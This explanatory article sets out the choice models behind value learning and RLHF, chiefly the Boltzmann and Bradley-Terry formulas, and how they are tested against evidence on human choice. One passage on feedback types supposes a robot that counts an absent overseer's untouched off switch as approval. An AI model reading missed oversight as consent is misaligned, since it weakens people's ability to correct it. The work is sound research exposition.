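# How models of human preference in value learning are tested against evidence on human choice

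## What do value-learning systems assume about human choice?

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, their actions or the ratings they give. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to the outcomes or behaviour a person wants more. Engineers turned to value learning because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A designer who tries to score everything that matters in driving a car or answering a medical question will leave something out, and a machine that maximises the written function will neglect it.

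A value-learning system can observe what a person chose but not the reward function behind the choice, so it needs a choice model to link the two. A choice model is a formula that turns a person's reward function into the probability of each choice the person might make. The system uses this formula to search for the reward function that would have made the recorded choices most probable. The result depends on the formula as much as on the choices. Suppose a chess player makes a move that loses the queen. If the choice model assumes that players always do what best serves their goals, the system will conclude that this player wanted to lose the queen. But if the model allows for players sometimes overlooking the opponent's reply, the move is weak evidence about what the player wanted.

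### The Boltzmann model

A perfectly rational chooser always takes the option with the highest reward. As a choice model this is brittle, since a single slip by the person would rule out the true reward function. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(choose c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum is over every available option c′. When the rationality parameter β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option. When β is negative, the person tends towards the worst option.

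With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. It rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and is one half when the scores are equal.

If one answer has a score of 2, another has a score of 1, and β is 1, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Doubling β raises it to 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. With β at 1, scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 4 and 2 would give 0.88, the same as doubling β, so comparisons alone are not enough to distinguish a careful chooser with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. If a third answer with a score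 of 0 is added to the original two, the three probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but the odds of the first against the second are still 2.7 to 1. Economists and psychologists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Learning from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The observed behaviour consists of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a driver's path through a junction. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for the problem in 2000. Methods from that period required the demonstrated trajectory to score at least as well as every alternative, a condition that a reward function of zero everywhere also meets. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir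 in 2007, and Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, used Boltzmann-type exponential models instead.

In those models the chosen option is a whole trajectory, and the options passed over are all the other trajectories the person could have produced. Twenty steps with four possible moves at each give about a trillion paths, so working systems often approximate the sum in the denominator. A common variant applies the formula one action at a time and replaces the reward with the total reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Either way, the formula describes someone who has weighed consequences many steps ahead and strays from the best plan only by chance. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting such a model is the mathematical dual of finding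 the most random behaviour whose average features match those of the demonstrations.

What a system can infer from a person's choice depends heavily on the paths the person did not choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot must get around a rug to reach a goal. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their choice gives evidence about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because some of the paths not taken never reach the goal. This extra information is real only if the person saw those other paths as options, and no one asked whether they did.

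### Learning from comparisons

For language models, a demonstration is an answer that an expert has written out in full. Such answers are expensive, and many qualities people care about, such as tone or tact, have no single correct example. Because judging answers is easier than writing them, the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adds human comparisons of answers to the demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages: developers first train the model to imitate good answers, next fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from where it started.

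The reward model is itself usually a language model. Developers remove its last layer, which predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. For each prompt x the training data hold a preferred answer, y-win, and a rejected one, y-lose. Training adjusts the network to minimise

Loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y-win) − r(x, y-lose) )

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the choices people made, with β fixed at 1. If the network's features stay frozen and only the last layer learns, this is logistic regression, one of the oldest tools in statistics, on the difference between the features of the two answers.

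Liu and colleagues use PRISM, a public dataset of human judgments, throughout their paper. One of its prompts asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a warning that its information might be out of date. A half-trained reward model might score the second answer 2 and the first 1. If the annotator (the person paid to compare the answers) prefers the second, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the annotator prefers the first, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly.

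Over many such judgments, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If 73 annotators in a hundred pick the second answer, the gap settles at 1. If all hundred pick it, the gap grows without limit, because widening it always lowers the loss. The reward model therefore measures the strength of a preference by how often annotators disagree. A trivial improvement that everyone notices gets a larger gap than an important one that a quarter of annotators miss. This ordering is correct if people err in the way the formula describes, but otherwise it is an artefact of the formula.

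Even unlimited data can determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same constant to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged. Developers therefore either fix the score of a reference answer or use the scores only to rank answers and measure the gaps between them.

Some newer methods drop the separate reward model, but some of these keep the choice model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces each answer's reward with a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. It then feeds the difference between the two answers' values into the same logistic function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts the common methods by the choice model each relies on. It places DPO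 and its variant SimPO under Bradley-Terry, along with standard RLHF. IPO instead fits a fixed margin with a squared error, and KTO learns from single good-or-bad labels with a loss that draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Human comparisons no longer dominate the training of language models as they once did. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correctness directly. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Comparisons are still the usual tool for such judgments. Annotators often mark how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the marks to "chosen" and "rejected"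 and trains with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Company disclosures from 2026 confirm that preference data remain in use. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Google's 2026 summary of Gemini's training data lists human-preference data beside instruction and reinforcement-learning data, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* did earlier. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is vaguer, mentioning information from users and human trainers that may or may not include comparisons. These statements do not establish how much weight comparisons carry against other training signals. There is also a market for preference judgments in evaluation. Arena, a company that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to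 Lambert.

### Where the formulas came from

The mathematics of these models is much older than value-learning systems. Zeng and colleagues trace the first uses of such models to the study of how people tell perceptual stimuli apart and how they choose a mode of urban transport. The work on perception goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. Thurstone supposed that a stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, produces a sensation that varies from moment to moment, and that a person comparing two weights reports whichever feels heavier at the time. The closer the weights, the more often the person gets the order wrong. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a bell curve, which yields an S-shaped formula very close to the logistic one.

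Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the logistic version in 1952 through work on the design of experiments. *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* gives a method for combining pairwise judgments into one ranking of all the items. An incomplete block is a batch of trials, such as one judge's sitting, that includes only some of those items. R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) built a general theory of choice on the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever else is on the menu. It follows that if each option's weight is its odds against any one reference option, the probability of choosing an option from a menu is its weight divided by the menu's total weight. Writing the weights as exponentials of rewards gives the Boltzmann model. Daniel McFadden brought the approach into economics in the 1970s, where it was used to predict demand. A Stanford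 textbook on learning from human preferences lists all four researchers as sources of the methods now in use.

Thurstone wanted a scale of sensation, Bradley and Terry a ranking, Luce a theory of choice probabilities and McFadden a forecast. None of them set out to discover what people ought to be given. In forecasting, a small error in the hidden score makes the forecast slightly less accurate. In value learning, the score becomes a target, and a powerful optimiser searches for the options that score highest. Those may well be the options whose scores are most wrong.

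### Why this formula and not another

The oldest of several justifications for the Boltzmann model, which economists call random utility, assumes that people choose the option that looks best to them but perceive its value with random error. On each occasion, the person perceives r(c) + ε(c) instead of r(c), where ε(c) is a random disturbance. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises in the statistics of extremes, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann model exactly. With two options, the person chooses A when ε(B) − ε(A) is less than r(A) − r(B). The difference of two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). The parameter β is the inverse of the spread of the disturbances. Random utility gives the formula a clear meaning, but the Gumbel assumption was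 chosen for mathematical convenience rather than derived from observations of people.

Jeon and colleagues prefer a justification based on how little the modeller knows. Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues represent such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the maximum by a fixed amount. They then ask what probabilities a modeller who knows only this should assign to the person's choices. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits the known average. The resulting probabilities are proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where β is set to produce that average. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

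Jeon and colleagues conclude from this that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. That conclusion is too strong, because Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold, whereas the derivation fixes only the average reward, and people who choose very differently can get the same average. If a person always takes the middle of three options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their average reward is 1, the same as a random chooser's. The derivation therefore sets β to zero, which models a perfectly predictable person as choosing at random. The argument is sound for a modeller who knows only how much reward people lose on average, but one who also knows that their mistakes follow a pattern has a reason to use a different model.

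Zeng and colleagues set out a third derivation, in which the person maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from some default pattern of behaviour. The penalty may represent limited capacity to process information. With a standard measure of the departure, the choice probabilities again follow the Boltzmann formula, but with each option's exponential multiplied by its default probability. The model can therefore include habits if the modeller knows what they are.

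### From comparisons to every kind of feedback

Besides giving demonstrations and comparisons, people reveal preferences by pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off, or saying "avoid the rug". Jeon and colleagues propose treating all of these as a single kind of choice, which they call reward-rational choice. To interpret a piece of feedback, a designer specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, which the person often never sees listed, and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function can score trajectories but not shoves or sentences. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before.

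| Feedback | Options the model assumes | Behaviour that stands for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory picked |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory performed |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The path so far, followed by standing still |
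| Instruction in words | Every instruction that would make sense in the setting | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | For reward, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person had expected |

The off switch shows how much the inferred reward depends on which options the person is assumed to have. The model treats pressing the switch as a choice between stopping and carrying on, and the probability of pressing is σ applied to β times the reward for stopping minus the reward for carrying on. By the same formula, leaving the switch alone is evidence that carrying on was better. That inference is reasonable if the person was watching, but if they had left the room, the robot has counted their absence as approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that the designer may get an unobserved option set wrong, which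 makes the inferred reward less accurate.

A finding about human behaviour altered the choice model's entry for punishment. Experiments by James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) showed that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, whereas a literal reading would treat each reward or punishment as a score for what the robot had just done. Jeon and colleagues chose the grounding to match the experiments.

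The scheme also lets a system combine different pieces of feedback. If they are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply, and each type of feedback can have its own β. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, and comparisons were the most informative later, for fine-tuning. The simulated teachers behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the finding is about using feedback efficiently when people fit the model, and the simulations did not test whether real people do.

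### Six assumptions

The Boltzmann model of human preference combines several claims, and each can be wrong on its own. A person might have consistent preferences but make errors that don't follow the distribution the model predicts. Or their errors might follow that distribution even though they had no preferences until they were asked. In outline, a system that learns values with these formulas assumes the following.

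1. There is a preference to find. It exists before anyone asks, and it stays put long enough for the label to be true when training uses it. Lambert doubts this, and holds that preferences drift during labelling and after it, and shift with the framing of the question.

2. One number per option is enough. Helpfulness, honesty, tone and length must all fold into a single score, the same score whatever the option is up against. If so, preferences cannot run in a circle, and new options cannot change the odds between old ones.

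3. Departures from the best option are noise of a known, fixed form. Errors are independent of one another, they depend only on the gap in reward, and β does not change from easy questions to hard ones. People will often confuse options that are nearly equal and seldom make a costly mistake. A bias that pushes everyone the same way has no place in the formula, and the learner will record it as something people want.

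4. The designer knows what quantity the person is judging. Someone who watches two clips of a robot might compare the results that each clip contains, or the quality of the decisions in it, and the same click means different things in the two cases.

5. All annotators share one reward function. Seventy-three people who firmly prefer A and twenty-seven who firmly prefer B produce the same data as one hundred people who each lean slightly towards A. Nor would a larger sample help: Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the hidden types of annotator behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

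6. What people choose is a guide to what they value. This is the oldest of the disputes. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 to the practice of reading preference straight off behaviour, and Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as a smoker does who would rather not want the next cigarette. A choice model could predict every purchase that smoker makes and still be wrong about what would count as helping.

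## How is a model of human choice tested?

Researchers have to test a choice model indirectly, because they cannot look up a person's reward function and compare it with the one a system has inferred. They either check whether people do something the model rules out, or set up a situation in which they already know the right answer.

### Testing an axiom

An axiom is a rule that choices must obey under the model, whatever the person's values, so a researcher can test it without estimating those values. For the Bradley-Terry model, the most useful rule concerns three options. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B is proportional to the gap between their scores. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3. If B beats C at the same rate, the odds that A beats C must be 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, or 84%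 of the time.

Any rate other than the predicted one counts against the model, even if the preferences are consistent. If A beats C 75% of the time, the choices break the product rule, but they still rank the options A, B, C. They also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. At 60%, only weak transitivity holds, which requires A to beat C more than half the time. The choices form a cycle only when the rate drops below 50%. Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split any set of pairwise preferences into a part that one score per option can explain and a part that circulates around loops. They show that the second part can be present even when the preferences as a whole are transitive. A study that looks for cycles and finds none has therefore tested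 much less than the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Ten options make 45 pairs but have only nine free score differences, so the model can fail in 36 independent ways.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, applied the product rule to 1.8 million user votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 non-tied votes between them, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The gap is about eight times the sampling error of the direct figure. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pair with at least three shared opponents, using separate votes for the direct and implied odds. The direct and implied odds agreed almost perfectly for unrelated models, but between versions of the same model the direct log-odds were about 1.28 times as large as the implied ones.

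The pairs of models were sorted by family before any votes were used. This matters because a researcher who can call any pair special after seeing the data will always find some that seem to be. But the test shows only that one score per model is not enough. It does not show whether voters judge similar answers more precisely or disagree about qualities that models in the same family share.

### Telling a violation from noise

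Someone who follows the model exactly will still sometimes contradict themselves. In the example with rates of 70%, 70% and 84%, a person who answers each of the three questions once will give circular answers about 15% of the time. One cycle therefore doesn't show that a person's choices violate the model.

Subtler violations take a lot of data to detect. If the true rate for A over C is 75% instead of 84%, a researcher with 100 answers on each pair will typically see a discrepancy of one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With about 170 answers on each pair, the expected discrepancy reaches two standard errors, but about half of such studies would still find a smaller one. Testing many triples can also produce false positives. Ten options contain 120 triples, so at the usual 5% threshold about six will look like violations even if there are none.

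For this reason, statisticians prefer to test a whole dataset at once. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) measure how far the observed rates are from the nearest set of rates that the model allows. With n options and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so adding either options or comparisons lets the test detect smaller departures. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) fits the Bradley-Terry model to 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models, then uses the fitted model to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes of the same size. These sets show how much circular structure arises by chance. The real votes contained more than nearly all the artificial sets (p = 0.008).

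Both Arena analyses pool the votes of many people, and pooling can create a violation that no individual commits. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are transitive.

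The same example limits what a failed transitivity test can prove. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which tests AI models rather than people, uses strong stochastic transitivity to separate noise from real incoherence, on the grounds that all random utility models satisfy it. They do when every option has one score and the errors are independent and identically distributed. But economists also count a population of people with fixed but different rankings as a random utility model. To show that individuals are incoherent, a researcher has to test them one at a time. At 170 answers per pair, that means asking each person about 500 questions on the same three options, and few people would think as carefully about the last hundred as about the first.

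### Predicting choices the model has not seen

A model either passes or fails an axiom test, and with enough data almost any simple model fails. Many researchers care more about how wrong the model is, so they fit it to some of the choices, use it to predict the rest, and score the predictions.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of choices in which the person took the option that the model rated more likely. Accuracy doesn't take the model's confidence into account. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 0.70 and one that gives it 0.99 are both 70% accurate. Their log losses differ, however. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice, the same quantity that reward-model training minimises. It is 0.61 for the first model and 1.39 for the second, which is far worse than the 0.69 (the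 natural logarithm of 2) scored by a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5. Raising e to minus the log loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the observed choices. For a log loss of 0.57, this mean is also about 0.57, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence.

Differences in log loss look tiny even when the error behind them matters. If the true rate for the two Llama models is 64.7%, a forecaster who says 60.3% has an expected loss only 0.004 per vote higher than one who gives the true rate. Bakshi and colleagues found that a correction for related models lowered the loss on held-out votes by about 0.001, from roughly 1.05 (their score counts ties as a third outcome), mostly by predicting ties better. But companies use the odds between related models to judge whether a new version beats the old one, so a small gain in log loss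 from correcting a broken assumption is poor evidence that the assumption is harmless.

The test also depends on which choices the researcher holds out. Bakshi and colleagues held out a random fifth of the votes, then a fifth of the model pairs, and then the latest votes. The random split is the easiest test because the same pairs appear in both the training and test data. Holding out whole pairs is a harder test of the one-score assumption because the prediction for an unseen pair has to come from the scores. Rival models with hundreds of parameters, which had to learn from the votes alone which pairs were special, did only slightly better than plain Bradley-Terry on random votes and worse on unseen pairs.

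### Why a score needs a floor and a ceiling

A log loss of 0.61 is perfect if people really do split 70 to 30, and poor if they nearly always agree. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, deal with this by placing a model's error between two benchmarks:

Completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The paper illustrates the measure with 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the sure payment they considered equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. A naive rule that predicts each lottery's average payout has a mean squared error of 103.8. A lookup table that predicts the average of other students' answers for each lottery has an error of 65.6, and no rule based only on the prizes and probabilities can do much better. Expected utility theory, which allows the value of money to be nonlinear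 but weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, has an error of 99.7. It is therefore 11% complete, meaning that it achieves 11% of the lookup table's improvement over the naive rule. Prospect theory, which also lets people weight probabilities nonlinearly, is 95% complete, although its error of 67.4 would look large without the lookup table for comparison.

The ceiling depends on what the researcher records. If people value the same lottery differently when it is presented differently, no model based on the lottery alone can predict the difference, as Liang (2025) points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. The measure then counts the effect of presentation as unavoidable error, along with all differences between students. A model can therefore be 95% complete without capturing any effect of presentation.

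A model's completeness also depends on the questions used to test it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one large set of games and 97% complete on another in which one move was clearly better than the rest. Estimating the ceiling on accuracy with a lookup table also requires many answers to the same question. Preference data for language models seldom include repeated answers (each Arena prompt is judged once), so the ceiling for a reward model is usually unknown.

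A model may also score highly only because it is flexible enough to fit anything. To check for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generated 100 random sets of answers in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), under little more than the constraint that people value better lotteries more highly. They fitted prospect theory to each set and divided its error by that of the naive rule. The average ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is zero if the model can fit everything and one if it never improves on the naive rule. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.29, so it was about 71% complete on the random answers, compared with 95% on the real ones. It would therefore have achieved most of its success whatever answers people had given. A version without the curved valuation of money was 91% complete on the real answers and had a restrictiveness of 0.49, which arguably makes it the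 more informative theory.

Holding data back guards against overfitting, but it does not remove this difficulty, because the researcher still chose the parameters to suit answers of the same kind. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore scores theories without fitting them, using parameter values reported in earlier studies. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, while disappointment aversion, a rival theory, keeps 3%.

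The design of the dataset determines which patterns of choice the Bradley-Terry model can rule out. The model rules out many patterns when the dataset compares every pair among ten options. If each prompt has only two answers, it can fit any pattern, because some gap between the two scores will match any choice rate between 0 and 1.

### Giving people the values

In all these tests the person's reward function is unknown, so a failed prediction could come from a wrong choice model or from a wrong estimate of what the person wants. An induced-value experiment removes the second explanation by giving participants a reward function, usually as points that convert into money. The researcher makes sure they understand it and then records their choices. The economist Vernon Smith argued in the 1970s that if people want the money and care about little else in the task, the payment schedule is their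 reward function during the session.

When the rewards are known, a researcher can also estimate the rationality parameter β, which comparisons alone cannot separate from the strength of a preference. If one option is worth 2 points and the other 1, and participants pick the better one 88% of the time, β is 2. The researcher can also fit several choice models to the same answers and check which one recovers the true point values, as one experiment using a delivery task did.

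Participants who are given a table of points may still act on their own values, for instance by steering around a crash that carries no penalty. A more fundamental limit is that learning the table gives them a preference in exactly the form the model assumes. The experiment can show how such a preference turns into choices, but not whether people have anything like it when they compare two poems or two pieces of medical advice.

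### Asking again

Asking annotators the same question twice helps distinguish random error from disagreement between them. Suppose 70% pick A over B the first time. If they all share one reward function and err independently, each has a 70% chance of picking A on every occasion, and 58% of them will give the same answer twice (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But if 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, all of them will give the same answer twice. The main practical difficulty is that people who remember their first answer tend to stick to it, so researchers space the repeats out or hide them among other questions.

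A rewording test keeps the options the same but changes the instructions, the order or the response scale. The Boltzmann model has no term for any of these, so if answers shift more than they do when the same question is simply repeated, something other than the options' rewards is affecting them. The test does not show which version, if either, brought out what the person values. Stability alone is only weak evidence that answers reflect the person's values, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer would also be consistent.

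### Refitting simulated data

Before using a fitting procedure on people's choices, researchers can test it on simulated ones. They generate choices from a known model and check whether the procedure recovers that model and its parameters. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues did this in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (2023) for tasks in memory, signal detection and risky choice. Their method selects each new question to make the candidate models' answers as easy as possible to tell apart. In most of their cases, competing methods took an hour and theirs took less than a minute, which is close to the speed needed for testing a live participant.

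Researchers need to choose questions carefully because rival models often agree. Given the two rates of 70%, Thurstone's bell-curve model predicts that A beats C 85% of the time, while Bradley-Terry predicts 84%. Even a researcher who knew the first two rates exactly would need some 8,000 comparisons of A with C to separate those predictions by two standard errors. Later proofs established that in some cases no amount of data would be enough. Simulation is an easy way to discover such problems. However, it does not test whether people resemble the simulated choosers, and a model should at the very least succeed on data it produced itself.

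### Why accuracy on held-out labels is a weak test

Developers commonly judge a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. This is a reasonable check that the network has learned the labels, but only a weak test of the assumptions about psychology. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so doubling β or replacing the logistic curve with another S-shaped one would not change it. And where each prompt has only one pair of answers, this check does not test the product rule.

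Successful training also doesn't show that the formula suits the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the preferences in the data, whether or not those preferences follow the model. They also show that the model can fit because of how developers assemble the pairs. If one source supplies the preferred answers and another independently supplies the rejected ones, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source was to produce it than the second. A developer who pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's in this way could get high held-out accuracy without any human having expressed a preference.

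The most serious weakness of testing on held-out labels is that they come from the same process as the training labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgments made under particular instructions and time pressure, by people who may favour a long answer because it looks helpful or a confident one that is wrong. If hurried annotators favour longer answers, the test labels will have the same bias, so a reward model that gives longer answers higher rewards will score better on the test than one that predicts what those annotators would have chosen with more time.

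Defenders of the formula can fairly reply that they never meant it to describe psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss. An approximation still has to hold where people use it, and the same book warns that the learned reward is underdetermined outside the range of the labelled data. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards answers that score higher than those the annotators saw, and held-out labels from the original batch provide the least information about those answers.

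Evidence from economics suggests that models of choice can rank differently when they are tested in a setting other than the one they were trained in. Liang reports a comparison of models of risk preference in which flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted best when the training and test data came from the same domain, but economic models predicted better in new domains, where the lotteries differed from those in training. An equivalent test of a reward model would train it on labels collected in one way and test it on labels collected in another, with different instructions, more time or a different form of question.

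## Do people act like noisy but rational planners?

When applied to a sequence of actions, the Boltzmann model treats departures from the best plan as random, independent of one another, and less likely when they lose more reward. Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to test because people repeat their choices.

### Repeated mistakes

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Suppose that, given the route lengths, the Boltzmann model puts the chance of B at 90% each morning and the chances of A and C at 5% each. The probability of four days of A is then about 6 in a million, yet the forecast for the fifth day is still 90% for B. The paper shows that the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories is the one that a single fixed policy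 would produce, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. So under the model, in any task, a person's earlier actions don't help predict the next one once the present situation is known.

The forecaster knows that the commuter wants a short walk, but a value-learning system has to infer what the commuter wants, so it would explain the same four days by changing the reward function. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that the commuter likes route A best, which gives A a 90% chance each day. Each day the commuter takes A multiplies the odds in favour of this hypothesis by 18. After four days the odds have grown by a factor of over 100,000, although the commuter may have made one decision, on Monday, and not thought about it since.

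Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(policy π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward that someone following policy π can expect. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but the person now draws a policy once and keeps it. An observer starts from this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. Suppose every commuter has a favourite route and takes it 90% of the time, and takes each of the other two 5% of the time. Before the first day, the observer thinks it 90% likely that a commuter's favourite is B and 5% likely that it is A. The observer's estimate of the chance that the commuter takes A the next day starts at 9%, rises to 46% after one day of A and 85% after two, and levels off at 90% if the commuter keeps taking A.

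Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns each string of random numbers into a different policy, or way of doing the task.

### Predicting people in a cooking game

They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings, from earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, covered three kitchen layouts in games of about three minutes. At each step, a model predicted which of six actions the player would take, given everything the player had done so far, and was scored by log loss. Since the game sets the objective, the test comes close to an induced-value experiment.

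In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing, which gives a log loss of about 1.79 when there are six possible actions. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games, even though it used no human data from before the game being predicted. A version built on the assumption that players are less consistent made worse predictions.

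The test makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing. The game advances six or seven steps a second, faster than most people press keys, so many of these pauses probably reflect reaction time rather than a choice to wait. When Laidlaw and Dragan left the pauses out, the Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the other two. They also ran a control that learned from each player's actions but was given no information about the objective. It did about as well as the policy distribution with the pauses included but poorly without them, so knowing what people are trying to do does help to predict their actions.

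Laidlaw and Dragan chose the noisiest setting of β at which the simulated cook still scored, rather than fitting β to the human games. A β of zero is random guessing, so a fitted β could not have done worse than random on the data used to fit it. A lower β might have predicted the recordings better, but the simulated cook would hardly ever have delivered soup.

### Plans made of familiar routines

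Habit is one source of repeated errors, and planning in large pieces is another. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. If this person takes the taxi, it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

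Their model keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to choices among ready-made routines as well as single steps. An observer sees only the steps, so the algorithm has to add up the probabilities of every sequence of routines and steps that could have produced them. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially.

Cundy and Filan tried the model on thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Each routine was "get to the page on X", where X was one of the pages that players visited most, such as United States, Europe or Earth. The model fitted best with about 150 routines. Without routines it fitted worse, and changing the amount of noise, which β controls, made almost no difference.

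Cundy and Filan then used each planner to infer the player's target from the first few clicks, choosing between the real target and a random page equally far away. Random guessing would be right half the time. The ordinary Boltzmann planner was right 62% of the time on average, and the planner with routines 66%. The gain is modest, and an older method with hand-built features, many of them based on the text of the articles, did better than either. They also left out every game in which the player used the back button, which is where players most plainly correct a mistake. And a player may head for "United States" because they don't know what an obscure page links to and a big page seems safer. That choice would come from ignorance rather than routine, but it would also produce systematic errors.

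### How noisy people are depends on what they are asked to do

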